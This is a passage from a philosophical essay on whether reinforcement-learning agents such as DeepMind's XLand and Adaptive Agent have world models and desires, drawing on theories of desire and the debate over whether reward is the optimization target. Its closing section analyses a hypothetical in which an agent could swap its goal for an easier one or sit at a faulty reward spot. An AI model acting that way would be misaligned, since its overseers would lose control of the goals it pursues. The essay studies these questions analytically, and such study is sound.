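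If r is 6, the chance of at most 6 successes is 35%, so a perfect agent turns right. If r is 7, the chance of at most 7 is 62%, so it turns left. By raising r one step at a time until the agent switches, we learn that the probability is close to 0.7. We can do the same for every other action and result. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the error depends on δ.

The paper also includes an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the proof's condition. Even so, the average error in the recovered model shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the proof to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The extended proof also requires success at far fewer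 goals.

The theorem is still hard to apply to DeepMind's agents. Getting near the purple pyramid may take many movements, but the goal has only one part, so its depth is 1. The same is true of the Adaptive Agent's goals, even when the agent has to trigger four production rules to satisfy them, because those rules are part of the world, not the goal. The error bound applies only when n is greater than 1, and the paper's result for depth 1 covers only goals that the agent must reach with its next action. Neither result covers goals like getting near the pyramid, which have one part but take many actions.

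XLand also breaks the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can't climb out of the chasm, and in XLand 2.0 it can't undo a dead end until the world resets. Treating all the rooms as one large environment breaks the assumption too, because the agent can't walk from one room to another. If we instead treat each room as a separate environment, the theorem applies only if the agent is good at a wide range of long goals in that particular room.

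Removing a ramp changes the environment but not the goal. *General agents contain world models* draws on an earlier theorem to argue that adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent that handled every new goal in familiar rooms might therefore still not know enough to cope with an altered room. Imperfect agents can also lack accurate information about rare events, such as a thrown slab landing in exactly the right place.

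The theorem also does not establish whether the agent uses its model to plan. The Sokoban experiments provide better evidence on this, because changing the network's plan changed what the agent did.

### How much carries over to XLand?

The DRC plans in Sokoban without running a separate search before it acts. DeepMind's two agents don't run one either, but the DRC shows that this doesn't rule out planning. We therefore can't conclude from the training algorithm that the XLand agent only follows habits.

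The differences between Sokoban and XLand are good reasons not to conclude more than this. The Sokoban agent sees the whole board, and every move has a predictable result. The XLand agent has a first-person view of a three-dimensional world where thrown objects roll and bounce, and its memory has no built-in location for each part of the room. The Adaptive Agent could ruin a trial with one careless action, as in Sokoban, but it can't plan around a hidden rule before discovering it.

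The Adaptive Agent's memory is a transformer, and there is a little evidence that transformers can represent goals that aren't labelled in their training data. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a six-layer transformer learned from records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world that didn't name the subgoals. Probes could identify the subgoals about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% in the later ones. But this doesn't show that the network used them, and its goals were much simpler than those in XLand 2.0.

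The Sokoban agent's blocked routes also differ in kind from the XLand agent's. When a wall appears in Sokoban, the agent can still solve the level by pushing boxes in the usual way along another path, and it has met walls in many positions before. The XLand agent had to discover a new use for an object, the slab.

The XLand agent's behavior at the ledge doesn't look much like the Sokoban agent's planning either. The Sokoban agent usually changes its route before the box moves, whereas the XLand agent's value estimate rose sharply only after the slab had landed. If the XLand agent plans at all, it most likely did so at that point, when it only had to get up a slope to a target it could see. Choosing the slab because it could become a ramp would take a different ability, which none of the experiments on smaller networks tested.

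## If a goal is represented, does the agent want it?

A satellite navigation system stores a destination and finds another way there when a road closes. The stored destination fits the definition of a represented goal, because it specifies what would count as success and helps cause the directions the system gives. But hardly anyone would say that the system wants to arrive. Its destination is an instruction that somebody else chose. Wanting also seems to require a motive, meaning the agent's own inclination towards the outcome.

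The XLand agent's goal also looks like an instruction, because a program picks it and supplies it again at every step, so the agent never has to remember it. But where a goal comes from doesn't settle whether an agent wants it. Hunger signals also come repeatedly from outside the parts of the brain that plan a route to food. Amir and colleagues describe a rat that prefers paths to food when it is hungry and paths to water when it is thirsty, and we don't conclude that the rat is merely following instructions. Swapping the goal mid-episode wouldn't settle the question either, because an agent that changes course could be following a new instruction or acting on a new motive.

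### Desire as a disposition to act

The most widely held theory of desire, in its simplest form, is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Desire*, 2009). Both DeepMind agents have such dispositions towards many of their goals. But this form of the theory also implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Michael Smith and others therefore prefer a stricter version, on which someone who desires an outcome is disposed to take whatever actions they believe are likely to bring it about. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of university slides comparing two papers on AI agents, attributes to Robert Stalnaker the related view that having beliefs and desires is a matter of having the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions.

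Smith's theory doesn't require good beliefs, so it can still apply to the XLand agent if the agent throws objects around with no idea what a slab can do. A guest who wants tea in a strange kitchen may open cupboards at random, then reach for the tea as soon as it comes into view. The XLand agent did something similar when its slab landed against the ledge. A supporter of the theory can therefore accept that the agent searches by an exploratory heuristic, attribute its poor foresight to a lack of knowledge, and still hold that it wants to reach the pyramid.

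The theory does need beliefs and desires to be different states that work together. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes such an account, which identifies desire by its role alongside belief rather than by any particular feeling. Philosophers often distinguish the two by their direction of fit. Suppose there is no milk in the fridge. If I believe there is, I should change my belief, but if I want some there, I should change what is in the fridge.

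The XLand agent's network has parts that resemble this division. According to Stooke and colleagues, one part estimates whether the relations in the goal currently hold, and training corrected it when its estimate was wrong. The goal description covers the same relations, but when it doesn't match the room, the agent earns reward by changing the room. The network also summarises what it has seen without using the goal, so in principle anything the summary records about a slab could serve many different goals, as a belief can. But DeepMind's researchers designed this division, and we can't assume that the trained network follows it neatly.

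Dennis Stampe raised a problem even for the stricter theory. A tennis player might believe that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and out of nervousness serve in exactly that way, without wanting a double fault. A supporter can reply with a variant from Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, on which a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions that satisfy it. The nervous player's belief doesn't have that function, but the XLand agent's response to its goal description plausibly does, because training kept the responses that achieved goals.

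### Desire as a source of learning

Timothy Schroeder thinks action is only a typical effect of desire. On his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. He argues from neuroscience that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the things we associate with desire, including action and pleasure, and that its output is a form of unconscious learning.

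If Schroeder is right, the finished XLand agent probably desires nothing. Reward drove its training, but the simulator calculated that reward from the actual positions of the objects, not from the agent's representation of them. The agent's value predictions did affect which actions training strengthened, but its weights no longer change, so none of its representations now drive that kind of learning, however hard it works to reach the pyramid.

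This result may seem strange, and the theory has an equally strange one in the other direction. A creature can desire sunny days without feeling good about them or being moved to do anything about them, as long as representations of sunny days drive its learning. Schroeder can reply that desire is a natural kind, like water, and that science may show that it lacks features we thought essential.

The Adaptive Agent is a better candidate. Its weights are fixed too, but according to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, training gives its memory a learning algorithm, so the reward from one trial can change what it does in the next. What it desires would then depend on which representation drives this learning. If only the reward input determines which combinations of objects the agent repeats, Schroeder's theory suggests that it desires reward. But if, with the reward input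 switched off, it would still repeat a combination whose result matched the goal description, its representation of the goal would be driving the learning.

### Desire and the agent's history

Fred Dretske also tied motivation to learning, but he focused on how a behaviour had come about. Take the example of a bird that pecks at red pellets and finds them good to eat. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and learning connects that state to pecking. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out Dretske's conditions for calling the pecking an action. An internal state must correlate with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce the behaviour when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. The state then causes the pecking because of what it indicates. For Dretske, desire determines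 which outcomes drive the learning.

Both DeepMind agents plausibly have many internal states that meet these conditions. For example, a state that indicates a slope up to the target could have come to cause climbing because slopes led to reward. A state that indicates that no route is visible could have come to cause throwing in the same way. Dretske's account therefore gives internal states a real role in behaviour whether the agent plans or relies on heuristics.

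Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned to answer "panda" when it was in states that correlated with pictures of pandas. It meets the conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its answers don't affect which picture it sees next, so it can't learn to give one answer to make a later success possible. Butlin therefore adds the condition that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, which is an output's contribution to success over a whole series of interactions. Reinforcement learning meets this condition. Carrying a slab across a room brings no reward in itself, but training can strengthen that behavior because of the reward that follows.

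On this view, both systems remained agents after their weights stopped changing, because their behaviour still resulted from the right kind of learning. A network that had learned only by copying one of them would not be an agent, even if it behaved identically in every room, so blocked-route experiments could not distinguish the two. The XLand agent began by copying a teacher, but it then had a great deal of reinforcement learning of its own.

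On Butlin's account, both agents have the goal of getting more reward over an episode. This is a goal in the thin sense that it supplies a standard for judging how well the whole system is doing. Butlin says the account isn't meant to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. An agent that only stirred up objects would have the same goal if reinforcement learning had produced the stirring.

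Other accounts of agency have stricter requirements for what happens when an agent acts. In later work, Butlin holds that only systems that search ahead act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model the results of its possible actions. The Adaptive Agent has no separate procedure for this when it acts, so it would meet the definition only if its memory and policy networks learned to do something similar.

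### Desire as a useful description

Dennett's intentional stance depends much less on an agent's history or internal workings. As *Decomposing Agency* summarises it, we treat something, such as a cat or a country, as an agent if assuming that it has beliefs and desires makes it easier to predict. On interpretations of this kind, a desire belongs to the whole system, so researchers needn't find a component that stores it.

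The XLand agent trained on about 700,000 games, so a list of what it does in each one would be enormous. The single sentence "It wants what its goal describes" lets us predict that the agent will look for a pyramid in one game and hide from an opponent in another, and it also applies to many games the agent has never played. A description of the agent's habits with slabs and spheres would have to mention the goal too, because otherwise we would predict the same behaviour in both games.

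Saying that the agent wants the pyramid is less useful when a route is blocked. To predict the fall into the chasm, we also have to assume that the agent believes every pit has a way out, and to predict the Adaptive Agent's repeated trips down the left-hand path, we have to assume a bias that outweighs its experience. Once we have added enough of these assumptions, we can predict more with fewer assumptions by describing the agent's routines instead. A follower of Dennett can accept this and say that the agent wants the pyramid to the extent that saying so helps us predict its behavior, which might be a great deal in ordinary rooms and only a little at the fork.

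Many people will find predictability too generous a standard, because even a marionette can behave as if it had desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) exclude such cases by adding that something has no mental states of its own if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. The puppeteer's plans explain every movement of the marionette, but nobody at DeepMind planned for a slab to land against the ledge, so this condition does not rule out the XLand agent.

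Microsoft fails because its employees' beliefs explain what it does, and a country would probably fail for the same reason. The online discussion *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* includes a related suggestion that corporations can achieve long-run goals even if the components that do the work don't want to achieve them. If that is right, reliably getting around obstacles is not enough for wanting, at least in the parts that do the work.

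### What a represented goal might lack

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man, Radioman, who has a mental state that makes him turn on radios. The state combines with his beliefs as a desire would, so if he believes a switch will turn on a radio, he presses it. But he sees nothing good about radios being on, and the state is unconnected to anything else he cares about. Many people feel that Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, even though he would presumably work around obstacles to do it.

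Butlin's 2024 paper, the other one in the slides, uses this case to argue that desire requires two things beyond representing a goal. First, the agent's way of choosing actions must be subject to a standard of whether those actions serve its goals. Second, the agent must acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together, such as learning from a shared reward signal, feeling frustrated when desires conflict, or reflecting on them.

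The XLand agent arguably meets the requirement about choosing actions, since training adjusted its choices according to whether they satisfied the goal. It meets this requirement better than a language model that learned mainly to predict the next word. But it doesn't acquire its goals in the way Butlin requires, because a program supplies each one and the agent can't revise it. The agent's failures in training did affect which goals it got later, because the program filtered out tasks that were too hard for it. But the filter didn't test whether the goals fitted together.

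Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would ask why such a requirement should apply to every desire. They argue that some AI agents built on language models plausibly have desires on nearly every leading theory, so anyone who disagrees must add a condition and justify it. The requirement may hold for most human desires without being part of what makes them desires. A drug addict's craving often conflicts with everything else the person wants, but most of us would still call it a desire, even if satisfying it doesn't make the person's life better.

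*Desire homuncularism*, a conference presentation, proposes instead that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler ones. It suggests that DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo doesn't "really care" about winning because it has no simpler desires. The XLand agent's goals are made of simpler relations, such as being near an object, but they don't rest on simpler desires. The agent doesn't get tired, and nothing bad happens to it if the pyramid stays out of reach. The proposal matches many people's intuitions about such systems, but it needs an argument for why a desire couldn't be complex from the start.

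Another way to look for a motive is to see whether it affects effort. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment in which language models could vary the quality of their work. Urging the models to try harder or instructing them to play a role changed the quality, but giving them the chance to bring about outcomes they had said they preferred did not. This test would be hard to apply to the XLand agent, because it states no preferences and effort has no downside for it.

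### The current goal, reward, or a set of tendencies?

If one of the more generous theories is right and the agents do want something, they might want the goal of the current episode. They might also want reward, because training adjusted both agents to collect as much of it as possible.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that this misunderstands reward, which strengthens whatever led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. Training strengthens an interest in reward only if the robot was already acting on that interest. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making them care about genes.

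This argument fits the XLand agent well. Its policy never received reward as an input, and in its final training it earned reward exactly when the goal was satisfied, so nothing it experienced could have taught it to prefer one to the other. The earlier generations are more complicated, because self reward-play taught them to reach the state in the goal description and then leave it. What an agent does with a goal description evidently depends on what training rewarded, not on the description alone. But this doesn't show that those agents wanted reward, just as our appetite for sugar isn't a desire for descendants because evolution produced it.

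The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the pseudonymous writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection seems strongest for agents that predict reward and use those predictions to choose actions. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent that learns to predict both its world and its rewards, somewhat as a person learns to expect that stubbing a toe will be unpleasant. The Adaptive Agent partly fits this description, because it learned to predict reward but doesn't run a separate search through possible futures before it acts. Turner has since accepted that his argument is weaker for language models, which, unlike DeepMind's two agents, are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

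Even if the Adaptive Agent always followed reward, it might not want reward. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx proposed treating reward signals as observations about what is valuable, rather than as the thing the agent is trying to get. A child playing "hot and cold" follows the word "warmer" to a hidden sweet without particularly wanting to hear the word. Similarly, when the rules of a task are hidden, the Adaptive Agent could be using reward to learn which combination of objects leads to its goal.

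The remaining possibility is that the agents have no overall aim, only tendencies that particular situations set off. The best-developed view of this kind is shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) summarises it as the view that experiences create context-based "shards" that determine behaviour. Seeing a juice pouch, for example, might activate a shard that favours plans that lead to juice, and this shard may have to compete with others that favour something else.

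The XLand agent has many habits that could be shards, such as tagging players who hold objects connected with its goal, and perhaps throwing objects around when it hasn't found a way to reach that goal. The Adaptive Agent's preference for the left-hand path, or for black cubes, could be another. Together, such tendencies could produce much of what the agents did when a route was blocked, including their mistakes, which are harder to explain if a single goal controlled their behavior.

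However, Pope and Turner offered shard theory as an account of human values. If they are right, our own desires consist of shards too, so finding shards in an agent would show that what it wants depends on the situation, not that it wants nothing.

ErisApprentice objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make what people learn to value less dependent on context. The breadth of training in XLand is a more serious problem for the theory. A tendency that is useful in only a few of 700,000 games would get little practice, whereas comparing the scene with the goal description helps in nearly all of them. Turner similarly suggested that when training is broad, every task might strengthen an interest in reward, while each specialised routine is strengthened only by its own task. If the same reasoning applies to goal descriptions, the XLand agent's strongest tendency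 should be the one least dependent on context, which is to make the goal description true, whatever it is.

### A new goal every episode

That tendency would outlast every particular goal. The XLand agent spends two minutes trying to reach a purple pyramid and may never have the same goal again, but its weights keep it ready to pursue the next one. Philosophers make a similar distinction between occurrent desires, which are affecting someone now, and standing desires, which aren't. For example, someone may want new skates for months while rarely thinking about them.

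A brief desire, such as a sudden craving for a mango, is still a real desire. So the agent may have wanted the pyramid even though its goal was later replaced. Some philosophers even say that only occurrent desires, those active at the moment, are real, and that a standing desire is just a disposition to produce them. On their view, the XLand agent could have a long series of short-lived desires and no lasting one.

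If the lasting disposition is a desire, the agent's desire for each episode's goal would be what Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder call a realizer desire. A waiter who wants to serve people well also wants the couple by the window to get their soup. Bringing the soup is an instance of serving people well, not a means to it. In the same way, reaching the pyramid would be an instance of achieving whatever goal the agent is given. This would also make the agent less like Radioman, whose urge is connected to nothing else he cares about.

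But there are two ways to describe the lasting disposition:

1. For any goal *g*, if the agent receives *g*, it is disposed to bring about *g*.
2. The agent is disposed to bring it about that the goal it has, whichever that is, comes true.

The two sound alike, but only the second has the same object in every episode. They would lead to different behaviour if the agent could change its own goal. Suppose the agent needs 400 steps to reach the pyramid, which leaves 500 steps in the rewarding state, and a panel beside the agent would replace the goal with standing on the red floor, which it could reach in 10 steps, leaving 890. The table assumes that the agent understands what the panel does. Its last column describes a different case, in which a faulty simulator gives reward at a spot far from the pyramid and the agent can detect the reward.

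| What the agent wants | Response to the panel | Response to the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| To reach the pyramid | Leaves it alone | Carries on towards the pyramid |
| That its goal, whichever it has, comes true | Presses it | Carries on towards the pyramid |
| Reward | Presses it | Stays at the spot |
| Nothing beyond its separate tendencies | Depends on which trained tendencies the panel sets off | Depends on which trained tendencies the spot sets off |

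Neither agent ever had a panel like this. Nothing they did during a training episode could change the goal description they received, so reward could not have favoured the second disposition over the first. The first is enough to explain everything they did. On Smith's theory, it is a readiness to acquire desires rather than a further desire, because it doesn't incline the agent towards any one outcome. An agent with only this disposition might want to reach the pyramid, but it would not want to be given goals, to keep its current goal or to have easy ones.
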